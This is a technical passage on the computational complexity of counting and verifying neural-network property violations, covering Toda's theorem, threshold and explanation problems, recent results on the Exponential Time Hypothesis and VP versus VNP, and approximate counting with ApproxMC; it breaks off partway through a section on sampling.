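The repair question becomes "is there a change w such that there is *no* violating input x?" For each w, random parity constraints on x replace the inner "there is" by a collection of parity questions. These have to become one parity question before the same step can remove the outer quantifier, and some simple arithmetic is enough for this:

- **Not:** adding one dummy solution turns an odd count into an even one and vice versa.
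- **And:** the number of pairs with one solution from each of two problems is the product of the two counts, which is odd only if both counts are odd.
- **Or:** "a or b" is the same as "not (not a and not b)".

Two nested parity questions also merge into one, because the number of changes w with an odd number of solutions x is odd exactly when the number of pairs (w, x) is odd.

The algorithm draws the random constraints before it considers any w, so the same constraints have to work for every w. An s-bit w has 2ˢ possible values, so the chance of failure for each has to be extremely small. Fried and Yaron calculate that about 8n(ln(1/ε) + s ln 2) repetitions keep the chance of any failure below ε, where n is the number of bits in x.

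Suppose w has 10 bits, x has 5 bits, and each of the two steps may fail with probability 1%. The inner step needs 456 copies of the network, and the outer step needs 367 copies of the result, for a total of 167,352 copies of the network. This number grows polynomially for a fixed number of quantifiers, but each additional quantifier multiplies it by another factor.

Many of these copies are needed only because the method has to leave exactly one solution, when any odd number would do. Fried and Yaron use a different kind of random constraint, which leaves an odd number of solutions with probability at least 7/16, regardless of the number of variables. The example then needs only 21 × 9 = 189 copies. They also prove that no method that only removes solutions and makes its random choices independently of the formula can succeed with probability noticeably above ½ on every satisfiable formula.

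Repeating this for every quantifier places the whole hierarchy within randomized polynomial time with a parity oracle. Fortnow (2009) gives a shorter proof in *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem*. He handles the first level as above, then applies an older theorem by Stathis Zachos, which states that if randomized algorithms can solve all of NP, they can solve the whole hierarchy. This theorem also holds when every algorithm involved has access to a parity oracle.

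*Almost-⊕P = BP·⊕P and a Random-Oracle Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2026) gives another proof, in which all levels of the polynomial hierarchy share one exponentially long random string. Every level then reduces to parity questions without further randomness. The difficult part is replacing the long string with polynomially many random bits, which became possible only through a 2026 result on the limits on how well polynomials can predict certain functions.

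### Replacing the randomness with one count

The algorithm still depends on random bits. For a random string r, let f(r) be the number of solutions in the final parity question. If the answer to the original question is yes, f(r) is odd for at least two thirds of all strings, and if the answer is no, f(r) is odd for at most one third. The number of strings that make f(r) odd therefore determines the answer.

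The sum of the counts doesn't determine how many of them are odd. For example, with three random strings, the counts 1, 2, 4 and the counts 1, 1, 5 both add up to 7, but the first list contains one odd number and the second contains three.

Toda's solution is to apply the polynomial g(y) = 3y⁴ + 4y³ to each count first. If y leaves remainder 0 modulo N, then g(y) leaves remainder 0 modulo N². If y leaves remainder −1 modulo N, then g(y) leaves remainder −1 modulo N². For the second claim, write y = kN − 1. Ignoring multiples of N², y³ equals 3kN − 1 and y⁴ equals 1 − 4kN, so

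3y⁴ + 4y³ = 3 − 12kN + 12kN − 4 = −1.

For example, 3 is odd, so it is congruent to −1 modulo 2, and g(3) = 243 + 108 = 351 is congruent to −1 modulo 4 because 352 is a multiple of 4. For the even number 2, g(2) = 48 + 32 = 80 is a multiple of 4.

The counts 1, 2 and 4 become 7, 80 and 1,024, which add up to 1,111, one less than a multiple of 4. The counts 1, 1 and 5 become 7, 7 and 2,375, which add up to 2,389, three less than a multiple of 4. In both cases, the distance to the next multiple of 4 equals the number of odd counts.

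There are 2^q strings of q random bits, so the modulus has to be larger than 2^q. Each application of g squares the modulus, so ten applications take it from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴, enough for 1,000 random bits. Each value g(f(r)) also has to be the number of solutions some checker accepts. Such a checker accepts groups of three or four of the original solutions instead of single ones, and uses a few extra bits to produce the factors 4 and 3. Each application of g makes the checker run up to four times as long, so ten make it about a million times slower. The slowdown is roughly the square of the number of random bits, so the checker still runs in polynomial time.

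The sum of these values over all r is also a #P function, because a candidate proof can include r. One oracle call returns the sum, and the sum's remainder gives the number of strings r with an odd count. The algorithm is now deterministic and answers yes if more than half of all strings have an odd count.

### Thresholds

A certification rule might accept a network if its violation rate is at most some threshold θ. Deciding whether the rate exceeds θ may look easier than computing the rate, since the answer is only yes or no.

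The case θ = ½ is already PP-complete when every setting of the input bits meets the precondition. The proof writes any polynomial-time checker as a circuit and builds a network that simulates the circuit gate by gate. On inputs of 0 and 1, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1) and "not a" is 1 − a, and these two gates can build all others. The network's inputs are the bits of the candidate proof and the forbidden output is 1, so the violation rate is the share of candidate proofs that the checker accepts.

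The reduction through 3-SAT from the previous section doesn't prove this. It preserves the number of solutions but adds a variable for every gate, so the solutions make up a much smaller share of all assignments. Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams proved in 2021 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula.

This creates a problem for the proof by Bournez and colleagues of PP-completeness for their three-neuron networks, which cites the majority question for 3-SAT as PP-complete. Their theorem still holds because the majority question is PP-complete for formulas with no limit on clause length. Their network can handle these formulas, since it checks every variable for each clause.

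To test whether a network with n input bits has more than a violations, one can shift the count so that the threshold becomes half of all inputs. The new network has one extra input bit. When that bit is 0, it behaves like the old network, and when the bit is 1, exactly 2ⁿ − a of the 2ⁿ inputs are violations. The new network therefore has more than 2ⁿ violations, half of its possible inputs, exactly when the old one has more than a. In the running example, six of the eight inputs are violations. With a = 5, the new network has 6 + 3 = 9 violations among 16 inputs, which is more than half, so the old network has more than five.

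An oracle for threshold questions is enough to find the exact count by binary search. In the example the count is between 0 and 8:

1. More than 4? Yes, so it is between 5 and 8.
2. More than 6? No, so it is 5 or 6.
3. More than 5? Yes, so it is 6.

With n input bits, n + 1 threshold questions are always enough to find the exact count. For the greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 6,273 questions for 2⁶²⁷² images. Deciding whether the rate is at most θ, for arbitrary θ, is therefore as hard as exact counting, up to a polynomial factor. By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for threshold questions can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

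The hardness result depends on allowing arbitrary θ. For the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, Akmal and Williams's result makes θ = ½ easy, but binary search over θ would still count satisfying assignments, so thresholds with many digits must be hard. For the image classifier, the last steps of the search use thresholds that differ by only 2⁻⁶²⁷². No certification rule needs this precision. If either answer is acceptable for rates within a small distance of θ, random sampling is enough.

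### Explaining a single decision

Some questions about networks combine a search with a threshold. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies explanations of a classifier's decision on one input. The question is whether there is a set of at most k input variables for which the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when those variables keep their values and all others are random.

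One of their examples is the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", which a small ReLU network can compute. On the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing only x₁ keeps this output with probability 75%, and fixing x₁ and x₂ keeps it with certainty. So one variable is enough for δ = 0.75, but δ = 0.9 takes two.

For ½ ≤ δ < 1, they prove that the question is complete for NP with a PP oracle. The NP part comes from choosing the variables, and the PP part from checking whether a choice reaches δ. This class contains every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with exact counts, including the whole polynomial hierarchy. A companion paper, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), notes that researchers assume this class to be much harder than either NP or PP.

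At δ = 1, a choice of variables is valid only if no setting of the others changes the decision, so the question drops to level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy. This problem is therefore easier in theory when certainty is required than when 99% is enough, presumably because a single counterexample suffices to reject a choice.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that the exact value of δ is somewhat arbitrary. They consider a version in which any answer is acceptable if the best set of size k falls short of δ by less than a gap γ. Random sampling can then replace the PP oracle. With γ = 0.05, their test of one set needs 879 samples. Even with the gap, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP. Here d is the number of input variables and α is any positive constant.

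### Running times and approximate counts

Toda's theorem compares the difficulty of problems but doesn't give running times, so it doesn't imply that exact counting takes exponential time. Nobody has proved that exact counting takes more than polynomial time. The theorem's proof also isn't a practical way to answer questions with several quantifiers. Fried and Yaron calculate that the textbook construction produces over 300 million clauses for a formula with three quantifiers, fifteen variables and twenty clauses. Their improved prototype isn't yet competitive with mature solvers for such formulas.

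The theorem also gives no evidence that approximate counting is hard, because its proof depends on the last digits of the count. In the example with three random strings, the sums 1,111 and 1,109 give different answers because the first is one less than a multiple of 4 and the second is three less. An estimate with an error of 1% is too imprecise to distinguish them.

A multiplicative approximation gives only the leading digits of a count, which are probably less useful to an algorithm than later digits. Green, Köbler and colleagues show in *The Power of the Middle Bit of a #P Function* that the middle binary digit of a #P function is as powerful as any other single digit, while the few digits at either end appear to be weaker. Approximate counting lies within the polynomial hierarchy, and an NP oracle is enough for it.

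## How firm is the evidence that exact counting is slow?

The statement that exact counting is slow can mean several things, which differ in how well researchers have established them:

- **No polynomial-time algorithm counts exactly.** This follows from P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.
- **Exact counting takes time exponential in the number of variables.** OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in October 2026 for formulas with short clauses.
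- **Exact counting takes more than polynomially many steps if each step is an addition or a multiplication.** Both companies proved this in November 2026.

### Polynomial time and P versus NP

A polynomial-time exact counter can exist only if P = NP. As far as anyone knows, exact counting could still be hard even if P = NP, so assuming that no such counter exists is slightly safer than assuming that P ≠ NP.

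P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. He doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. (He also admits, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years, so his forecast deserves some caution.)

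The main evidence for P ≠ NP is that decades of attempts to find fast algorithms have failed. Similar evidence supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, and that hypothesis turned out to be false.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

k-SAT is the version of 3-SAT in which each clause has at most k literals. With n variables, trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^√n time.

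OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n) for every fixed k, ignoring a polynomial factor. Anthropic's has the same bound. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for any positive c, so ETH and its counting version are both false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

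Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The same approach works for a formula from an earlier section, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃). Each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The first clause becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Multiplying the two polynomials and adding up the results for all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, five.

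If the clauses had no variable in common, one could count for each clause separately and multiply. They share x₁, so the method replaces x₁ in the second clause by (1 − T)x₁ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number:

1. At T = 0, nothing has changed, and the sum is the count we want.
2. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃. The first clause then has three satisfying assignments and the second has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3.
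3. For general T, the sum is 5 − 2T. The algorithm doesn't know this formula, but it can compute the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 and follow the line back to T = 0, where it finds 5.

For a large formula, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and no value of T separates the clauses completely. The method must go through many combinations of values for the remaining links, and it also needs first and higher derivatives at each T. This extra work keeps the running time close to exponential.

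### How small the improvement is

The new bound divides the exponent n by √log n / log log n, up to an unknown constant. With natural logarithms, this quantity is about 1.4 for a million variables and only 2.8 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant is 2, the general bound would be smaller than 2ⁿ only for formulas with more than about 10³² variables. If the constant is 3, the threshold would be about 10¹²⁶ variables.

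The algorithm's actual constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try all assignments. The version with the best bound tries all assignments on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does so on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, so no computer could store a formula large enough for either version to help.

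Anthropic's algorithm is impractical for the same reason. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) compares it with the best earlier algorithms and improves several of its steps. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the improvements lower the size at which it becomes faster than those algorithms from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. That is still more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. He also shows, using the main term of the running time, that no algorithm in a class containing all the known constructions of this kind can provide a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Tuning the constants therefore won't make this approach practical, although a different approach might work.

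The refutation mostly affects what one may assume in a proof. The exponent in the running time is still n^(1−o(1)), which for large enough n exceeds n^c for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the weaker *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any such c. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

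Their argument also applies to network verification. The reduction from 3-SAT produces a network with one binary input per variable, so a verifier or exact counter that ran in 2^(n^0.99) time on n input bits, up to a polynomial factor, would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

### What the new algorithms do for networks

The new algorithms take formulas as input, so using them on a network requires translating it into a formula first. The gate-by-gate translation used earlier for checkers turns a network with n input bits and N gates into a formula with n + N variables and at most about three clauses per gate. Since N is usually much larger than n, the formula has roughly N variables.

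For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the bound improves slightly to 2^O(v/√log v), where v is the number of variables. With v = n + N, this beats the 2ⁿ runs of plain enumeration only if N grows more slowly than n√log n. In *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for simulating quantum circuits, with qubits in place of input bits. They find that most well-known quantum algorithms use too many gates to meet it.

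Ordinary neural networks also have too many gates. A neuron that depends on all n input bits needs at least n − 1 two-input gates. If each neuron has its own gates, a layer of h such neurons needs at least h(n − 1), so h would have to grow more slowly than √log n for the network to have few enough gates.

For example, a classifier for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 input bits. If it has 100 hidden neurons that each read the whole image, the hidden layer takes at least 627,100 gates, and the formula has at least 633,372 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound would be about 2^173,000, far worse than the 2^6,272 network runs that plain enumeration takes, though neither is feasible.

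Slightly larger encodings lose the advantage. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the bounds no longer give subexponential time when a problem on n vertices needs on the order of n log n variables. Fortnow makes a similar point about Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a given total. This is also a verification question about a single weighted sum of n binary inputs. The new algorithms don't beat the best known method, which takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, because adding n long numbers takes too many gates.

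The networks that do benefit are the ones from the hardness proof. When a network comes from a 3-SAT formula, each hidden neuron has only three inputs and computes one clause. One can translate the neurons back into clauses without extra variables and count the violations in subexponential time.

This doesn't extend to all networks with one hidden layer, because the clause gadget works for clauses of any length and still matches satisfying assignments to violations one to one. Brunner and colleagues note that another hypothesis remains open, namely that no algorithm decides formulas with clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)n) time, apart from a polynomial factor, for any fixed ε > 0. If it is true, no verifier or exact counter can run in 2^(0.99n) time on every network with n input bits. Exponential time may well be necessary for networks, then, even though it is no longer necessary for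 k-SAT.

### Lower bounds for verification that assumed ETH

Some published results on network verification rely on ETH. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study networks with d real-valued inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most h neurons per hidden layer. Among other questions, they ask whether any input makes the output positive.

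A simple algorithm lists the regions of input space on which the network is linear and checks each one. There are at most on the order of h^((ℓ−1)d) regions, so the running time is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but it can still be enormous. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this expression is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

Froese and colleagues ask whether the exponent really has to grow with d and ℓ. Their results rest on different assumptions:

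| Result | Assumption | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are NP-hard | none for the hardness itself; P ≠ NP to rule out polynomial time | unaffected |
| The questions are W[ℓ−1]-hard in d, and hard for every finite level of the W-hierarchy in ℓ | none for the hardness itself | unaffected |
| For fixed ℓ, the running time is at least h^Ω(d) | ETH | unsupported |
| For fixed d, the running time is at least h^Ω(ℓ) | ETH | unsupported |

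W-hardness in d is evidence that no algorithm runs in time f(d) times a fixed power of the instance's length, however fast f grows. The exponent of h therefore probably has to increase with d, but W-hardness doesn't determine how quickly. The argument that it increases quickly enough to make listing all regions essentially optimal relies on ETH. Listing all regions could still be essentially optimal even if ETH is false.

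The W-hardness results don't assume ETH, but they have lost some indirect support. They matter only if W-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms. ETH was one reason to believe this, because it implied that finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph requires a running time whose exponent is proportional to k.

One can recover nearly the same bound in d from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Froese and colleagues turn a graph whose vertices have k colours into a network with a number of inputs proportional to k. The network has a positive output if the graph contains k mutually connected vertices, one of each colour. The problem of colouring a map or graph with three colours reduces to this one:

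1. Split the v vertices of the graph to be coloured into √v groups, and list the valid colourings of each group. There are at most 3^√v per group.
2. Make each listed colouring a vertex of a new graph, and connect two of them if they belong to different groups and don't conflict.
3. Look for √v mutually connected vertices, one from each group. Together they colour the whole original graph.

An algorithm that answered the question about positive outputs in time h^(d^0.99) could be used to solve three-colouring in time 2^O(v^0.995), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent of h must therefore grow almost in proportion to d, at least for algorithms without a large extra factor f(d).

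### Circuits that only add and multiply

The one unconditional result concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant has the same terms, but half have a minus sign, as in ad − bc.

The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is the number of ways to give every worker a different job, where an entry is 1 if a worker can do a job and 0 otherwise. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is #P-complete even for these matrices, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also count a network's violations in polynomial time. The determinant is easier to compute because its signs allow Gaussian elimination.

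An *algebraic circuit* builds a polynomial from variables and constants by adding and multiplying, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP is the class of polynomial families whose circuit size, degree and number of variables can all be kept polynomial. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all 0–1 settings of some extra variables, so a sum can have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits.

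Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart on 24 November 2026, Beijing time, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Anthropic's proof, which Fortnow describes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)).

The bound is n raised to a power proportional to the cube root of log n. It grows faster than any polynomial because that power increases with n, but the increase is slow. For a matrix with a million rows, log₂ n is about 20 and its cube root is about 2.7. The best known circuits for the permanent have size roughly 2ⁿ, so the proof leaves open almost the whole range between polynomial and exponential size.

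The result also doesn't carry over to ordinary computers, which, unlike algebraic circuits, can compare numbers, inspect single bits and branch on the outcome. An algebraic circuit can't compute even a single ReLU on all real inputs, because max(0, t) is not a polynomial. An ordinary program for the permanent of a 0–1 matrix also only has to return the right number for those matrices, while an algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial.

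Fortnow compares two questions to illustrate how much weaker algebraic circuits might be than Boolean ones. Deciding whether an "and" of many "or" clauses is ever true is NP-complete. But a randomized algorithm can easily decide whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point from a large enough range.

The closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that some #P functions have no polynomial-size circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with depth O((log n)²), where depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit. This would be weaker than proving that some NP problems lack polynomial-size circuits of any depth, but Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the weaker statement.

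## How well can violations be counted with an NP oracle?

A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate any #P function to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the instance's length and 1/ε. Anyone who could answer NP questions quickly could therefore also estimate a network's violation count to within 1%, however rare the violations are. Larry Stockmeyer developed the theory behind this in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983) and *On Approximation Algorithms for #P* (1985).

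Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, a survey of Stockmeyer's work, gives the theorem in a deterministic and a randomized version. The deterministic algorithm never fails, but it needs an oracle for level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy. The randomized algorithm needs only an NP oracle and has a small chance of returning a bad estimate. (Some later papers credit the randomized version to Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who published in 1986.)

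Approximating the number of violations with much less than an NP oracle would be hard, because a multiplicative approximation is zero only if there are no violations, so computing one also determines whether any exist.

### Thinning out the violations

The algorithm adds random parity constraints, as in Toda's proof, but stops earlier, while enough violations still satisfy them to estimate the total number.

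Suppose a network has 30 input bits and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 violations. Each random parity constraint keeps about half of the remaining violations, so 14 constraints leave about 2⁶ = 64. The algorithm counts those with the oracle and multiplies by 2 for each constraint. If it finds 61, its estimate is 61 × 2¹⁴ = 999,424, about 5% too low.

An NP oracle makes it easy to count the survivors because there are so few. Whether at least 50 violations meet all 14 constraints is an NP question, since a list of 50 different violations that meet them is a short proof. Binary search over such questions finds the exact number. The same approach fails for the original count because the list would have a million entries here and exponentially many in general.

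The method works equally well for rare violations. If the network had 6,272 input bits and still 2²⁰ violations, 14 constraints would again leave about 64 of them, whereas sampling inputs uniformly at random would in practice never find one.

### Why the estimate is usually close

A constraint such as "the first bit is 0" would also halve the set of all inputs, but it might keep every violation or none, because the violations might all share the same first bit. A random parity constraint avoids this. Any two violations differ in at least one bit, and the constraint includes an odd number of the differing bits with probability ½. Whether one violation survives therefore gives no information about whether any other particular one does, a property called *pairwise independence*.

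With N violations and m constraints, each violation survives with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the expected number of survivors is μ = N/2ᵐ. For pairwise independent events the variances add up, which makes the variance of the number of survivors N × 2⁻ᵐ(1 − 2⁻ᵐ), slightly less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the chance of a large error:

Pr[the number of survivors is off by at least εμ] ≤ 1/(ε²μ).

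In the example, μ is 64 and the standard deviation is about 8. The number of survivors differs from μ by 32 or more with probability at most 1/16, so the estimate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true count with probability at least 15/16.

Pairwise independence is weaker than full independence. If three violations a, b and c all meet a parity constraint, so does the input a ⊕ b ⊕ c, their bitwise sum without carrying. This matters when the violations have a regular structure. Suppose the 2²⁰ violations are exactly the inputs whose first ten bits are 0. Then 14 random constraints leave exactly 64 of them about 98.4% of the time, and in nearly all other cases leave none or 128. The variance of this count is still about 64, but it comes almost entirely from rare draws with very large errors.

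Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, observed the same pattern in real circuits. The average variance depends only on the number of solutions, but the variance of individual draws is heavy-tailed. He proposes sampling a few solutions first and avoiding constraints that combine into a parity on which all the samples agree. In the example, a draw is bad when some combination of its constraints involves only the ten fixed bits. Avoiding such draws would give exactly 64 survivors every time. This could plausibly help with networks too, since a precondition often fixes many input bits.

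### Finding the right number of constraints

The algorithm doesn't know N, so it doesn't know how many constraints to add. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 6*, solves this with an approximate comparison between the count and a power of two. To compare the count with 2ᵏ, the algorithm adds k − 5 constraints and asks the oracle whether at least 48 solutions survive:

- With 2ᵏ⁺¹ or more solutions, the expected number of survivors is at least 64, and the answer is yes with probability at least ¾.
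- With fewer than 2ᵏ solutions, the expected number is below 32, and the answer is no with probability at least ¾.
- In between, either answer is acceptable.

The algorithm repeats each comparison a number of times proportional to log n and takes the majority answer, so all the comparisons are likely to be correct. For k up to 5, the oracle can compare the exact count with 2ᵏ directly. The algorithm tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns 2ᵏ for the first k where the answer is no.

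For the network with 2²⁰ violations, the answer is very likely yes up to k = 19 and no at k = 21. At k = 20 it can be either, so the algorithm returns 2²⁰ or 2²¹. In general, its estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true count.

### Sharpening the estimate with copies

Being able to estimate the number of violations within a factor of 2 is enough, because applying the same method to several copies of the network gives a closer estimate. Suppose a combined network consists of t copies with separate inputs, and a combined input counts as a violation only if every copy violates the property. If the original network has N violations, the combined one has Nᵗ. The t-th root of an estimate of Nᵗ that is within a factor of 2 is an estimate of N within a factor of 2^(1/t).

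Eight copies of the example network have 240 input bits and 2¹⁶⁰ violations. If an estimate of that count is between 2¹⁵⁹ and 2¹⁶¹, its eighth root is between about 962,000 and 1,143,000, which is within a factor of about 1.09 of the original network's true count. Getting within a factor of 1.01 takes 70 copies. A factor of 1 + ε takes roughly 0.69/ε copies, so the combined network stays polynomial in size.

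Leaving more survivors also improves the estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, 4/ε² expected survivors keep the chance of an error above ε to at most ¼. For an error of 1%, that is 40,000 survivors, so the choice is between a network 70 times as large and a much longer list of violations. Practical tools mostly use the longer list.

### Removing the randomness

The deterministic version checks whether suitable constraints exist instead of choosing them at random. Stockmeyer based it on ideas from Michael Sipser.

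Any m parities of the input bits define a function that maps each input to an m-bit fingerprint. Given a list of m such functions, we can ask whether each violation has, under at least one of them, a fingerprint that no other violation shares.

If there are at most 2ᵐ⁻¹ violations, some list of m functions singles out every violation at least once. A random function fails to single out a given violation with probability at most ½, so all m functions fail with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, and the expected number of violations for which they all fail is at most ½. If there are more than m × 2ᵐ violations, no list can single out all of them, because each function has only 2ᵐ possible fingerprints and can single out at most 2ᵐ violations.

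Whether a list exists that works for all violations is a level 2 question. The smallest m for which such a list exists determines N up to a factor of 4m. In the example, that m is between 16 and 21. A factor of 4m is much cruder than a factor of 2, but copies help here too, and a hundred copies of the example network reduce the factor to about 1.1.

It isn't known whether a deterministic algorithm can approximate the count with only an NP oracle. Fortnow mentions that Stockmeyer constructed a "relativized world", in which all algorithms can also query an artificial oracle, and that deterministic approximation is impossible there. Hashing arguments like the ones above work in every such world, so improving on the deterministic version will probably take a different kind of argument.

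### ApproxMC

The method was purely theoretical for about two decades, until modern SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, provided a good substitute for the NP oracle. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) introduced ApproxMC in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* and described it as the first scalable counter with a multiplicative guarantee for formulas that are an "and" of many "or" clauses. The user chooses ε and the acceptable chance of failure, δ.

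ApproxMC doesn't make copies of the formula. It adds parity constraints until the number of surviving solutions, which this literature calls the size of a *cell*, falls below a threshold. Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, give the threshold as

1 + 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)².

At the usual setting of ε = 0.8, the threshold is about 73, and the guarantee allows any estimate between 56% and 180% of the true count. The threshold rises to about 1,300 at ε = 0.1 and about 101,000 at ε = 0.01.

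To count a cell, the tool uses the solver to find a solution, adds a clause that excludes it, and repeats until no solutions are left or the count reaches the threshold. If the original formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, the tool returns the exact count without using parity constraints.

The 2013 version drew new constraints for every cell size it tried, so a cell with 15 constraints could turn out larger than one with 14, and the tool went through the sizes one by one. According to *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), the number of solver calls therefore grew linearly with the number of variables n. ApproxMC2 draws one ordered list of constraints and uses the first m of them. Each cell then contains the next one, so adding constraints never makes a cell larger, and a search that skips ahead finds the right m in about log n steps. For a network with 6,272 input bits, ordinary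 binary search needs to check about 13 cells instead of up to 6,272.

A single run still has a noticeable chance of failure, so the tool repeats it and returns the median. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reduces the number of runs needed at ε = 0.8 from 21 to 5 for δ = 0.1, and from 117 to 19 for δ = 0.001. The median is too low only if at least half of the runs are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high, so the number of runs needed depends on the more likely of the two errors. The earlier analysis used the chance of either error. Yang and Meel round the estimates in a way that allows a much better bound on the more likely one.

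For 6,272 input bits, counting takes 21 runs with 13 cells each and up to 73 solver calls per cell, for a total of up to roughly 20,000 calls. Shaw and Meel give a general bound of O(log n × log(1/δ)/ε²) calls. The number of calls is therefore rarely the obstacle, but each call can take exponential time, and the parity constraints may make the calls harder to solve.

### How many oracle calls are necessary?

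Stockmeyer also proved that, for fixed ε and δ, an algorithm needs about log n calls to an NP oracle. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues summarize his argument in *Approximate Model Counting* (2023). The count can be anything up to 2ⁿ, so the algorithm needs about n possible outputs to cover the range. Each call returns yes or no, so q calls can distinguish at most 2^q cases. With 6,272 input bits and ε = 0.8, the algorithm needs about 3,700 possible outputs and therefore at least 12 calls.

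When a formula is satisfiable, a SAT solver also returns a satisfying assignment, which gives n bits rather than just a yes or no. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this extra information doesn't allow far fewer calls. Approximate counting would still take about log n calls, up to a factor of log log n, even if the solver returned a uniformly random solution each time.

The proof covers algorithms that learn about the formula only by asking for a solution within a set they choose. ApproxMC works this way, but an algorithm that analyses the formula's clauses or the network's weights doesn't. The result therefore doesn't rule out faster counters that exploit the structure of a particular network.

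### Counting and sampling

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximate counting and near-uniform sampling are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. A *near-uniform sampler* returns each solution with nearly the same probability. The equivalence holds for problems where fixing one bit of the solution gives a smaller problem of the same kind. Counting a network's violations is such a problem, because a fixed input bit's contribution can be added to the constants of the first layer.

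To sample with a counter, one chooses the bits one at a time. The formula from the earlier sections, (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), has six satisfying assignments:

1. Three of the six have x₁ = 1, so set x₁ = 1 with probability 3/6.
2. If x₁ = 1, two of the remaining three have x₂ = 0, so set x₂ = 0 with probability 2/3.
3. If x₂ = 0 as well, one of the remaining two has x₃ = 1, so set x₃ = 1 with probability 1/2.

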